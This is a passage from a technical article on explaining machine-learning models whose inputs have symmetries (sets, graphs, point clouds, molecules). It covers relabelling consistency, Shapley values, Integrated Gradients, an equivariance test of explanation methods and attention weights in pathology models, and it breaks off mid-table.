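# Explaining models whose inputs have symmetries

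## Symmetric inputs and what an explanation of them must satisfy

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers developed many of these methods on photographs, where the parts are pixels. Many models take other inputs, such as a collection of image patches from a tissue slide, a network of acquaintances, the points a laser scanner records from a chair, or the atoms of a drug molecule. The parts of these inputs have no fixed order. A program that stores a set must list its elements in some order, but any order would work equally well.

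Pixel (10, 12) is the same place in every image of a given size, whereas which element of a set is "element 3" depends only on how the set happens to be stored. *MiSS* (2026), which presents an explanation method for classifiers of 3D shapes, draws the same contrast between the regular grid of an image and point clouds, which are sparse, unordered and irregular. The difference causes problems for the model itself, even before anyone tries to explain it. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025), when an ordinary image network receives a point cloud as a list, its internal features depend on the order of the list, and reordering the points can change the predicted class. Designers can sort the elements before the model reads them, train on many reorderings (which gives only approximate independence of order), or merge the elements with an operation that ignores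 order, such as a sum. Explaining the resulting model is still a separate problem, because a scoring method may treat "input 3" as if it had a fixed identity.

### Symmetry, invariance, equivariance

A symmetry is a transformation of the input that leaves its meaning unchanged. The symmetries of a type of data form a group, which means that doing nothing is a symmetry, applying two in succession gives another, and each has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the numbers 4, 7 and 7 form a multiset (a set that allows repeats), which can be stored as the list (4, 7, 7). Its symmetry group consists of the six ways to permute the three positions.

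A function f is invariant if f(πx) = f(x) for every symmetry π and every input x. The sum is invariant because it is 18 for both (4, 7, 7) and (7, 4, 7). Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *On permutation-invariant neural networks*, point out that a function on ordered lists counts as a function on sets exactly when it has this property. A function is equivariant if applying a symmetry to its input applies the same symmetry to its output, so that f(πx) = πf(x). Subtracting the mean from each number is equivariant because reordering the numbers reorders the results in the same way. For example, it turns (4, 7, 7) into (−2, 1, 1) and (7, 4, 7) into (1, −2, 1).

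*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) defines the orbit of an object as everything the group can turn it into. Under reordering, the orbit of (4, 7, 7) has three members, (4, 7, 7), (7, 4, 7) and (7, 7, 4), which all represent the same collection. The six permutations yield only three lists because swapping the two 7s changes nothing. That swap is a symmetry of this particular input, in addition to the general freedom to reorder.

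A symmetry of a particular graph is called an automorphism. It is a relabelling that gives back exactly the same graph. Water, for example, can be represented as a graph of three atoms in a row, H–O–H. Swapping the labels of the two hydrogens returns the same graph, but swapping a hydrogen with the oxygen does not, because the middle atom would then be a hydrogen. Hydrogen cyanide, H–C–N, also has three atoms in a row, but its only automorphism is the relabelling that changes nothing. Two parts of a graph are in the same orbit if an automorphism can carry one to the other. In water, the two hydrogens form one orbit and the oxygen forms another. Work on explanations mostly uses "orbit" in this sense.

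The symmetry that applies depends on what the storage format leaves arbitrary.

| Input | Arbitrary choice in storage | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Order of the elements | All permutations |
| Graph | Numbering of the nodes | Permutations, acting on the nodes and on the table of their connections together |
| Point cloud | Order of the points, and often the orientation | Permutations, often combined with rotations |
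| Molecule in space | Numbering of the atoms, and the coordinate frame | Permutations combined with rotations and translations, often also reflections |

Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, explain the last row. A chemist needs coordinates to describe a molecule, but the choice of axes has no physical meaning. The total energy must therefore be invariant under rotation, while the force on each atom is a vector and must rotate with the molecule. SO(3) is the group of rotations of space, and O(3) also includes reflections; adding translations gives SE(3) and E(3), respectively. Energy is the same for a molecule and its mirror image, so O(3) or E(3) suits it, but a property that differs between mirror images needs SO(3) or SE(3). For point clouds, *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) handles translation by centring each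 cloud, which leaves rotations (with or without reflections) and permutations.

A model need not have every symmetry that its data could have. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) studies a point cloud classifier that is invariant to the order of the points, and its tests on that classifier cover only this symmetry. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) stresses that a symmetry determines which inputs a model must treat as the same, but that a model may also fail to distinguish inputs that no symmetry connects.

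### Three families of attribution

Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each input number. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces the simplest version, the saliency map, to 2013 work on images. A widely used refinement, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". It averages each number's derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the number to get its score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline. If the model computes the sum of squares and the baseline is all zeros, the list (4, 7, 7) gets the scores 16, 49 and 49, which add up to the output, 114.

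Removal methods, also known as perturbation methods, remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describes 26 existing methods this way and sorts them by how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise the results. The simplest summary is the leave-one-out score, the change in output when one part is removed and the rest stay. LIME instead masks many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the outputs. In images, removing a part usually means painting over it. In an example from *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels is cut into four squares, and a removed square turns black. Leave-one-out scores have a well-known weakness. If a model returns the largest number in (4, 7, 7), deleting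 any single element leaves the output at 7, so all three scores are zero even though the 7s determine the output.

Shapley values repair this by removing parts in every combination. They come from the theory of cooperative games, in which a function v gives the worth v(S) of every group S of players; here the players are the parts of the input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

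φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, and |S| is the size of S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all n! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is thus the average contribution of a part over all orders in which the parts could arrive. For the largest number in (4, 7, 7), with the empty group worth 0, the 4 contributes only when it arrives first, in two orders out of six, and gets 8/6, about 1.33. Each 7 gets 17/6, about 2.83. The three values add up to 7.

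The number of groups doubles with each extra part, so in practice programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups. The best-known method for doing this is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It is also one of Covert's removal methods, because v(S) is undefined until someone chooses how to represent a missing part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential in the procedure. When the parts are statistically dependent, replacing the missing ones with reference values gives different Shapley values from averaging over what usually accompanies the remaining parts. The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

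### Relabelling consistency and equal treatment

Suppose a model is invariant under reordering the parts of its input x, and let e(x) be the list of scores that some method assigns to those parts. Two requirements on e seem natural, and papers often conflate them.

Relabelling consistency is equivariance of the explanation: e(πx) = πe(x) for every relabelling π. If the stored order changes, each score must follow its element. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a faithful attribution for an invariant model has to behave in this way, and they measure how far popular methods depart from it. (For an explanation that lists influential training examples, the right behaviour is invariance, since those examples do not move when the input does.)

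Equal treatment concerns a single input in a single order. It requires that parts that are interchangeable for the model get equal scores. In game terms, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every group S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j must have the same value. The two 7s above satisfy this condition, and each gets 17/6.

Relabelling consistency implies equal treatment, and the proof takes one line. Let π be a relabelling that maps the input to itself, so that πx = x. Then

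e(x) = e(πx) = πe(x).

The list of scores stays the same when π reorders it, so each part must have the same score as the part π sends it to. In water, the two hydrogens must have equal scores. More generally, all parts in the same orbit have the same score.

Equal treatment does not imply relabelling consistency. A method could return Shapley values when the elements are in ascending order and otherwise split the output evenly. Equal elements would always get equal scores, but the 4 would get 1.33 when the input is (4, 7, 7) and 2.33 when it is (7, 4, 7). Equal treatment also places no constraint on the scores when no two parts are alike. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses a game of three players who are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone, 3, 5 and 7 in pairs (players 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5.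 No two players are interchangeable, but relabelling consistency still applies. If players 1 and 2 swap names, the values must become 2.5, 1 and 4.5.

The pairwise condition from game theory can also miss ties in graphs that relabelling consistency requires. Four nodes in a ring all belong to one orbit, because a quarter turn carries each node to the next, so all four must tie. But suppose a group of nodes is worth the number of links inside it. Take neighbours a and b, and a node c that lies next to b and opposite a. Together with c, b forms a link and a does not, so a and b are not interchangeable in the pairwise sense. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) therefore treats the division into orbits as the natural extension of the pairwise notion.

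Much of the confusion arises because "symmetry" is used for both relabelling consistency and equal treatment. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* calls relabelling consistency "anonymity" and equal treatment "symmetry", and notes that other authors often use "symmetry" for the stronger condition. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states the equal-treatment axiom and then describes it as reflecting anonymity. Lundberg and Lee held that equal treatment was redundant for SHAP because another of their axioms implied it, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample. In *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) observe that existing axiom systems for attribution include some form of symmetry axiom but never require relabelling consistency itself.

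For methods that use a baseline, meeting both demands depends on the choice of baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves for one gradient method that the scores move with the input when the baseline moves too. If only the input moves, the symmetry must leave the baseline unchanged, which for reorderings means using the same reference value at every position. Crabbé and van der Schaar require such a baseline, and their guarantee covers only symmetries that permute the input numbers, as reordering does. It does not cover rotations in space, which mix a point's coordinates. Equal treatment also requires equal baselines, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains. For example, if the model is the sum of squares and two inputs of 7 have baselines of 0 and 5, Integrated Gradients gives them scores of 49 and 24.

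Relabelling consistency is also a reasonable requirement only if relabelling the inputs doesn't change the model's output. A language model's output can depend on the order of its prompt, so scores that change with the order may describe the model correctly.

### Difficulties that recur

Images already lack a neutral baseline, and black, blurred and average pixels are all used. The problem is worse for sets, because an element made of zeros is still an element. A model that computes the mean outputs 6 for (4, 7, 7). Deleting the 4 raises the mean to 7, so the 4 appears to have lowered the output by 1. Replacing it with 0 lowers the mean to 4.67, so the 4 appears to have raised the output by 1.33. Similarly, a point at (0, 0, 0) in a point cloud is still a point, in the middle of the object. If every point of the baseline must also stay put under every rotation, all of them have to be at the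 centre, which leaves the cloud without a shape.

Deleting an element avoids the need for a fake one but can change the kind of object. An image with a black square is still an image of the same size, but water without its oxygen is two unconnected hydrogen atoms, and a model trained on molecules may have had nothing like that in its training data. Its output then reflects how unusual the remaining input is as well as how important the missing atom was. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs among the common failures of attribution in general. They are hard to avoid with graphs and molecules, because one deletion can split the object in two.

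A method that satisfies relabelling consistency must give every member of an orbit the same score, which creates ties. Xu and colleagues show that in graph networks the tied scores are equal except for rounding in the last digit. A chemist who asks for the few most important bonds may therefore get only one of two identical groups, chosen by the order of an array.

Finally, scores for set elements cannot be meaningfully averaged by index across inputs. An analyst with a thousand aligned face photographs can average the scores at pixel (10, 12) and learn something about that region of the face. But averaging the scores of "element 3" over a thousand sets mixes the scores of unrelated elements, and the sets may differ in size. For example, if the collection of 4, 7 and 7 is stored once as (4, 7, 7) and once as (7, 7, 4), averaging the Shapley values by index for the function that returns the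 largest number gives the first slot 2.08, which is not the score of the 4 or of either 7.

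## A test of explanation methods on models with known symmetries

One can check whether an explanation method satisfies relabelling consistency by transforming an input, explaining both versions and comparing the results. Crabbé and van der Schaar formalized this test in April 2023. Earlier robustness studies had mostly made small changes to images and examined only feature importance, another name for attribution. The new test allows any transformation that leaves an invariant model's output unchanged, such as a complete reordering of the atoms in a molecule. It also covers example importance, which scores training examples by their influence on a prediction, and concept-based explanations, which indicate whether the model's internal activations contain a human concept, such as "this object has a foot".

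### Two metrics

Let G be a finite group of symmetries, |G| its size, and ρ the matrix by which a symmetry acts on the input. For an explanation e and an input x, the metrics are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(ρx), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(ρx), ρe(x)]

Both sums run over all symmetries in G, and s measures how similar two explanations are. For lists of real numbers, s is the cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). For lists of yes-or-no answers, s is the share of entries that agree. A method that respects the symmetry exactly gets a score of 1.

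Equiv is the right metric for feature importance, and Inv is the right metric for example importance. Inv also suits concepts, since shifting a heartbeat recording in time should not add or remove any.

Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the scores. The authors accept this because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes neither the ranking nor the ratios. But when all scores are positive, cosine similarity can also be high for inconsistent explanations. For example, the method that returns Shapley values for ascending lists and otherwise splits the output evenly violates relabelling consistency, but its Equiv is still 0.97 when the model outputs the largest number in a list and the input is (4, 7, 7).

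### Why gradients follow the symmetry

Suppose that f(ρx) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives, by the chain rule,

ρᵀ∇f(ρx) = ∇f(x),

where ∇f(ρx) is the gradient at the transformed point and ρᵀ is the transpose of ρ. Hence ∇f(ρx) = (ρᵀ)⁻¹∇f(x). Rotations, reflections and permutations all have orthogonal matrices, for which the transpose is the inverse. In that case (ρᵀ)⁻¹ = ρ, and

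∇f(ρx) = ρ∇f(x).

The plain gradient of an invariant function is therefore equivariant under every orthogonal symmetry. This can fail when the symmetry is not orthogonal. For example, doubling one number and halving another leaves their product unchanged, but this transformation is not orthogonal. It moves the point (1, 1) to (2, ½), and the gradient of the product changes from (1, 1) to (½, 2). Equivariance would require the new gradient to be (2, ½).

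Integrated Gradients needs two further conditions. With baseline b, its scores are

e(x) = (x − b) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + t(x − b)) dt,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the symmetry leaves the baseline unchanged, so that ρb = b, then ρx − b = ρ(x − b). The path from the baseline to the new input is then the transformed version of the old path, and the gradients along it transform in the same way. Both factors now carry a ρ, and the last step is to take it outside the product: ρu ⊙ ρv = ρ(u ⊙ v). Permutation matrices satisfy this equation because they only move entries around. Rotations mix entries, so for them it generally fails.

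For example, the squared distance of a point in the plane from the origin is invariant under rotation. At (3, 4), with the origin as baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the coordinates scores of 9 and 16. A quarter turn takes the point to (−4, 3), where the scores are 16 and 9. But applying the same turn to the original scores gives (−16, 9), so the scores don't rotate with the point. The plain gradient does, as it should, going from (6, 8) to (−8, 6).

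Removal methods need the same two conditions. The score of entry i is f(x) minus the output when b_i replaces that entry. Suppose a reordering moves the entry in position j to position i. Removing it now writes b_i into the list instead of b_j. The two altered lists are reorderings of each other only if b_i = b_j. Take a model that adds up its inputs, with the baseline (0, 0, 5). In the order (4, 7, 7) the scores are 4, 7 and 2, and in the order (7, 7, 4) they are 7, 7 and −1, so the score of the 4 drops from 4 to −1. Rotations also break removal methods, because replacing one coordinate of a point has no counterpart after a rotation that mixes the coordinates.

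Permutation matrices can represent symmetries of images as well as those of sets and graphs. Rotating an image by 90 degrees permutes its pixels, as does mirroring it or shifting it so that pixels leaving one edge return at the opposite edge.

Whether an example-importance method is guaranteed to give invariant explanations depends on which part of the model it uses. Influence functions and TracIn estimate how a training example affected the loss on the input, and they use the input only through that loss. If the architecture is invariant, the loss is the same for both versions of the input, and so is the explanation. Other example-importance methods compare the activations of an internal layer. Their explanations are invariant if that layer is, but the layers before the pooling step are usually only equivariant. The same holds for concept classifiers, which also use internal activations.

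### Seven datasets, twelve methods

Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the test to models from the literature whose designers had built in, or at least favoured, a particular symmetry.

| Dataset | Input and model | Symmetries tested | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Heartbeats of 187 time steps; convolutional network | Cyclic shifts in time | 1,000 |
| Mutagenicity | Molecules as graphs; graph network | Renumberings of the atoms | 433 |
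| ModelNet40 | Clouds of 1,000 points; Deep Set, a network that pools over the points | Reorderings of the points | 1,000 |
| IMDb | Film reviews of up to 128 tokens; bag-of-words network | Reorderings of the tokens | 500 |
| FashionMNIST | Pictures of clothing; convolutional network | Horizontal and vertical shifts | 500 |
| CIFAR100 | Photographs; WideResNet | Quarter turns and reflections | 500 |
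| STL10 | Photographs; WideResNet | Quarter turns and reflections | 500 |

Five of the seven models are exactly invariant, so any score below 1 on them is due to the explanation method. The two photograph models are only approximately invariant. Feature importance methods that needed a baseline used zeros, which every symmetry in the table leaves unchanged.

A cloud of 1,000 points has far too many orderings to try, so the scores for the molecules and the point clouds are estimates from 50 random symmetries per input. With 1,000 inputs, the chance that the average score is off by more than 0.02 is below 1 in 10,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. For the 433 molecules the bound is weaker, at about 1 in 38, but the estimates had visibly levelled off by 50 samples in both cases. The paper describes the IMDb scores as exact, which is puzzling, since 128 tokens have more than 10²¹⁵ orderings.

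On the molecules, only Gradient Shap fell clearly short of 1. On the point clouds, Feature Permutation did too. Both methods use random baselines. Gradient Shap averages gradients between the input and these baselines, and Feature Permutation replaces a feature with its value from another input. A random baseline generally changes under the symmetry, so the proofs above do not apply. In five failures of Gradient Shap on FashionMNIST selected for display, the shift barely changed the classifier's prediction, but the cosine similarity between the maps was only 0.06 to 0.21.

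Part of this failure may be sampling noise. A method that draws random baselines can give different scores each time it explains the same picture, and Equiv does not distinguish this variation from a real failure to follow the symmetry. Running the method repeatedly on the unshifted picture would show how much is noise.

The loss-based methods were invariant throughout. On the point clouds, three methods that use internal activations, SimplEx, CAV and CAR, were not fully invariant when applied to an equivariant layer. SimplEx reconstructs an input's activations as a weighted mixture of those of training examples. CAV detects concepts with a linear classifier, and CAR does so with a kernel-based one. Applying CAV to an invariant layer instead brought its invariance score to about 1.

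Three of the paper's five guidelines follow from these results. Users of feature importance should choose a baseline that the symmetry leaves unchanged and a method that preserves this invariance. Users of example importance should prefer loss-based methods, or otherwise read from an invariant layer. Users of concept classifiers should also read from an invariant layer.

### Averaging over symmetries

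If a method lacks the invariance it should have, averaging can supply it. The averaged explanation is

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(ρx).

Transforming x beforehand only reorders the terms in the sum, so the result stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this averaging with CAV and CAR on the heartbeats and the clothing pictures. The invariance score rose steadily with the number of symmetries in the average and reached 1 when the average included the whole group. It rose faster for CAR than for CAV.

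Averaging takes one run of the method per symmetry, which means 187 runs for a heartbeat and 100 for a clothing picture. A point cloud has too many orderings to run them all, so the average uses a sample and is only approximately invariant. Averaging also changes what the explanation means. For a concept classifier, the average is the fraction of equivalent inputs in which the classifier finds the concept. The paper recommends methods that are invariant by design, with averaging as a fallback. Its fourth guideline is to add symmetries to the average until the invariance is good enough, but only if the model itself is invariant.

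The formula suits concepts and training examples, but it ruins a saliency map. Take the Shapley values for the largest number in (4, 7, 7), which are 1.33, 2.83 and 2.83. Over the six orderings, each position holds the 4 twice and a 7 four times, so every position gets an average of 2.33. The differences between the elements have disappeared. To preserve them, each map must return to the original order before it enters the average:

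e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ⁻¹e(ρx).

This averaging returns 1.33, 2.83 and 2.83 again for the Shapley values, because they were already equivariant. If a method is not equivariant, averaging turns it into an equivariant map. When a symmetry σ is first applied to the input, each term ρ⁻¹e(ρσx) equals σ(ρσ)⁻¹e(ρσx), so σ can be moved in front of the sum, leaving the same average as before.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average for vision transformers, image models that cut a picture into square patches. Saliency maps for these models often show a grid that comes from the patches and has little to do with the picture. The method rotates the image slightly, computes the map and rotates the map back, then averages the maps from 50 such samples. A grid that stays fixed while the image turns ends up at a different angle in each returned map, so averaging blurs it out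 but preserves features that turn with the image. The rotations stay within 20 degrees, a range in which the models' predictions change little.

On one such model, DeiT-III, the highest-scoring location fell inside the object in 65.8% of cases, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. On an older model, ViT-B, the gain was only 1.8 percentage points, and another method placed more of its total score inside the object. Wróbel and colleagues also discard part of the gradient and add random noise to the inputs, so averaging over rotations accounts for only some of the improvement. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of samples.

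### Models that are almost invariant

Many networks have no exact symmetry but learn an approximate one, for instance from training on shifted or rotated copies of the data. The most troubling results in Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper come from two such cases.

The architecture of the WideResNets for photographs favours invariance under rotation and reflection, but training can break that invariance. In one model, predictions remained almost invariant during training while gradients lost their equivariance. The second case used rebuilt versions of the heartbeat and clothing networks. The originals pool over all positions, which makes them invariant to shifts. The rebuilt versions keep the positions separate, and one of them was trained on randomly shifted copies of the data. Its predictions became almost invariant, but its feature importance scores broke the symmetry substantially.

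This can happen when a function has a small ripple, as in f(x, y) = x + y + 0.01 sin(1000x). Swapping x and y changes the output by at most 0.02. But the derivative with respect to x is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, while the derivative with respect to y is always 1. The derivation above requires f(ρx) and f(x) to be equal everywhere, since functions that are only close can have very different derivatives.

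Integrated Gradients would smooth out this particular ripple, because it averages along a path. In the experiments that was not enough. The authors ran the STL10 network on CINIC-10, a set of similar images from another source, and the average scores were consistent with those on STL10:

| Method | Metric | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Equiv | 0.87 |
| DeepLift | Equiv | 0.85 |
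| Gradient Shap | Equiv | 0.81 |
| Influence functions | Inv | 0.99 |
| TracIn | Inv | 0.99 |
| Representation Similarity, later layer | Inv | 0.98 |
| Representation Similarity, early layer | Inv | 0.64 |
| SimplEx, later layer | Inv | 0.87 |
| SimplEx, early layer | Inv | 0.83 |

DeepLift compares the activations for an input with those for a baseline, and Representation Similarity compares them with those for each training example. Integrated Gradients, unlike Gradient Shap, has been proved equivariant for exactly invariant models, but the two differ by only 0.06 in this test. The loss-based methods' results hardly worsened.

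When a model is only almost invariant, it is less clear whether a drop in the score is the explanation method's fault. The gradient is still the correct derivative of the model, and a faithful description of a slightly asymmetric function should be slightly asymmetric. The paper acknowledges this but expects a faithful explanation of an almost invariant model to be almost equivariant. That expectation is reasonable for someone who wants to know which parts of the picture the prediction depends on, but less so for someone who wants to know how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, because that response may differ between the two versions of the picture. The fifth guideline is a warning that a method that respects the symmetry of an exactly invariant model may fail on one that is almost invariant. A test on an idealised model therefore cannot replace a test on the model in use.

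### Attacks that exploit symmetries

In the older attacks that Sarpong and Commey summarise, an optimisation program searches for a tiny input perturbation that greatly changes a gradient-based explanation map but barely changes the prediction. The search returns a perturbed input without showing why it works.

In *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2024) used algebra instead of a search to construct attacks. A March 2025 follow-up, *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Explainability Models*, extended the method to other path methods, LIME and neural conductance, which scores internal neurons. An attack here is a transformation from some group that changes no input number by more than a set threshold and alters the explanation but leaves the model's output exactly the same.

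The transformations come from the weights of the first layer, so the attacker needs access to the model. This layer usually computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights, and the rest of the network receives only the result. If Wu = 0 for some nonzero list of numbers u, then adding u to the input doesn't change the network's output. Such a u always exists if the first layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs. Multiplying the input by a matrix g with Wg = W also leaves Wx unchanged. These transformations form continuous families, and the 2025 paper proves that each family has members close enough to the identity to stay under the threshold.

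These are symmetries of the model, and they may not correspond to anything meaningful in the data. A model whose first layer only adds up its inputs gives the same output for (4, 7, 7) and (5, 6, 7), although they are different collections. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the entries of the first list scores of 4, 7 and 7, and those of the second 5, 6 and 7. By the definition above, this is a successful attack if the threshold is at least 1. But both explanations are correct about what each entry contributed to the sum. The definition counts any change in the explanation, including one that equivariance would require, so a successful attack does not by itself show that the explanation is wrong.

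The attack does show how much the scores depend on the baseline. Simpson and colleagues prove that methods like Integrated Gradients give matching scores if the input, the baseline and the model all transform together. In the example, the scores change when (1, −1, 0) is added only to the input, but adding it to the baseline as well restores the scores 4, 7 and 7. An invariant baseline solves the problem for reorderings, but none exists here because adding a nonzero u moves every point.

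### What a perfect score leaves open

An explanation that gives every element a score of 1, whatever the model and the input, has a perfect Equiv. An explanation that scores each element in a set of positive numbers by its own value also has a perfect Equiv. For a model that returns the smallest number, this explanation ranks the elements in exactly the wrong order, and the test cannot detect the error. Averaging saliency maps over all orderings without mapping them back also passes, because the scores are equal at every position and reordering them changes nothing.

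The score is therefore useful for rejecting methods but much less useful for choosing among those that pass. Crabbé and van der Schaar present it as one measure among several. On the heartbeat network trained with shifted copies, they compared it with sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation under a tiny perturbation of the input. Methods tended to have lower Equiv on inputs where their sensitivity was higher, but the correlations were only between −0.23 and −0.62, so neither measure can replace the other.

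Stricter symmetry conditions do not necessarily help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes two conditions for functions that are unchanged when two features are swapped. The weak condition requires the features to have equal scores only when the swap also leaves the input unchanged, while the strong condition requires equal scores on every input. Under the strong condition, if a model adds two numbers, both must get the same score even when one is 4 and the other is 7. For any model of sets, this would force all elements to tie on every input, whereas relabelling consistency forces ties only between elements in the same orbit.

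Other recent work places the requirement on the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines a model as interpretable with respect to a set of human concepts if its output stays the same under every nearby change that leaves those concepts unchanged. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers so that their explanations become equivariant. They argue that earlier training methods of this kind aligned gradient-based maps, which can agree even when the predictions rely on different parts of the image. Their method divides an image into regions and searches for a small group that suffices for the prediction. It then trains the model so that the mirrored image leads to the mirrored regions in the same order.

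On a vision transformer, this raised the stability of the explanations, measured by the overlap between the regions selected before and after mirroring, from 0.14 to 0.27. With two earlier methods that align maps, stability was 0.14 and 0.13. Accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. However, the improvement depends partly on the explanation method. When Jiao and colleagues located the evidence with the search method used in training, the top-scoring spot lay on the object in 89% of images, up from 82%. With a gradient-based method, the figure stayed at about 86 to 87%.

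## Crediting the members of a set, as in tissue slides split into patches

Many neural networks for sets share one design. The network turns each element x into a list of numbers φ(x), adds up these lists and applies a second function ρ to the total:

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ).

The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so f is invariant under reordering for any φ and ρ. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved the converse, that every invariant function has this form for some φ and ρ, when the elements come from a countable universe such as the whole numbers. For real numbers, their proof covers only sets of a fixed size. In one experiment, networks were trained to add sets of at most ten digits and then tested on sets of up to 100. Deep Sets did much better on the longer sums than recurrent networks, which read the digits as a sequence.

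If ρ returns the total unchanged, each element contributes φ(x), whatever else is in the set. With any other ρ, the contribution can depend on the rest of the set. Suppose the elements are 3, 3 and 1, φ leaves them unchanged, and the model outputs 1 if the total is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Removing any one element leaves a total of at least 4, so every leave-one-out score is 0. Any two elements total at least 4 and no single element does, so the 1 and both 3s each have a Shapley value of 1/3.

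### The set 3, 3, 1 under three kinds of pooling

Designers often replace the sum with another pooling operation, such as the mean or the maximum. PointNet, a network for 3D point clouds, uses the maximum. Even if φ and ρ both leave numbers unchanged, the choice of pooling changes the scores:

| Pooling | Output | Leave-one-out scores of 3, 3, 1 | Shapley values of 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
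| Maximum | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 4/3, 4/3, 1/3 |
| Mean | 7/3 | +1/3, +1/3, −2/3 | 23/18, 23/18, −2/9 |

The Shapley values treat the output for an empty set as 0.

Under sum pooling, each element gets its own value from both methods, and adding a fourth element would change none of these scores.

Under maximum pooling, removing either 3 leaves the other as the maximum, just as with the 7s in (4, 7, 7), so every leave-one-out score is 0. In the smaller set 3, 1, the 3 would score 2. Leave-one-out scores can miss a fact repeated in a text for the same reason. Shapley values split the credit between the 3s, but they also give 1/3 to the 1, even though a single 3 would produce the same output without it. Finding what suffices for the output requires a different measure. For slides, *ReaMIL* (2026) uses the size of the smallest group of patches that supports the prediction. Here that size is one, because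 either 3 is enough on its own.

Under mean pooling, the leave-one-out score of an element x is (x − m)/(n − 1), where m is the mean and n the number of elements, so elements above the mean score positive and those below it score negative. The 1 gets −2/3 because the other elements are larger; in the set 1, 0, 0 it would get +1/3. The scores always add up to 0, so they cannot divide the output among the elements. They also shrink as the set grows, because removing one of 10,000 elements barely moves the mean. Shapley values add up to the output minus the value assigned to the empty set. An empty set has no mean, so someone has to choose that value, and choosing 2 instead of 0 would lower all three Shapley values by 2/3.

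### Slides as bags of patches

Explanation methods for sets are probably most developed in pathology. A scanned tissue slide can have billions of pixels, so software cuts it into patches, often more than 10,000. Having pathologists label every patch would be too expensive, but each slide usually comes with a diagnosis. Multiple instance learning trains a model on such data. Each training example is a set, called a bag, whose elements are called instances, and only the bag has a label. In the classical version, each patch k has a hidden label y_k of 0 or 1, and the slide's label is the largest of these, so a slide is labelled as tumour if any of its patches contains tumour.

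Training on a maximum is difficult because gradients tend to vanish, and a fixed mean cannot adapt to the task. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average with learned weights instead:

z = Σ a_k h_k, with a_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j) and u_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k).

Here h_k is the list of features that an image network computes for patch k, and V and w are learned. A classifier then turns z into a prediction. This attention pooling is a case of the Deep Sets form, since a network can sum exp(u_k)h_k and exp(u_k) separately, and ρ can divide the first sum by the second. If all the u_k are equal, z is the mean of the patch features, and if one u_k is much larger than the rest, z is almost equal to the features of that patch.

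Ilse and colleagues also suggested using the weights a_k to find the patches that trigger the label. Pathology software commonly displays these weights as a heatmap over the slide.

### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Attention weights pass the symmetry test of the previous section, but they describe only one step of the computation.

Suppose the classifier computes a tumour score s = c·z + b, where c is a list of learned numbers and b a constant. Inserting the formula for z gives

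s = b + Σ a_k (c·h_k).

Patch k therefore adds a_k(c·h_k), and the sign comes entirely from the second factor. Take three patches and set b to 0:

| Patch | Attention weight | c·h | Term in the score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −2.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | +1.2 | +1.63 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

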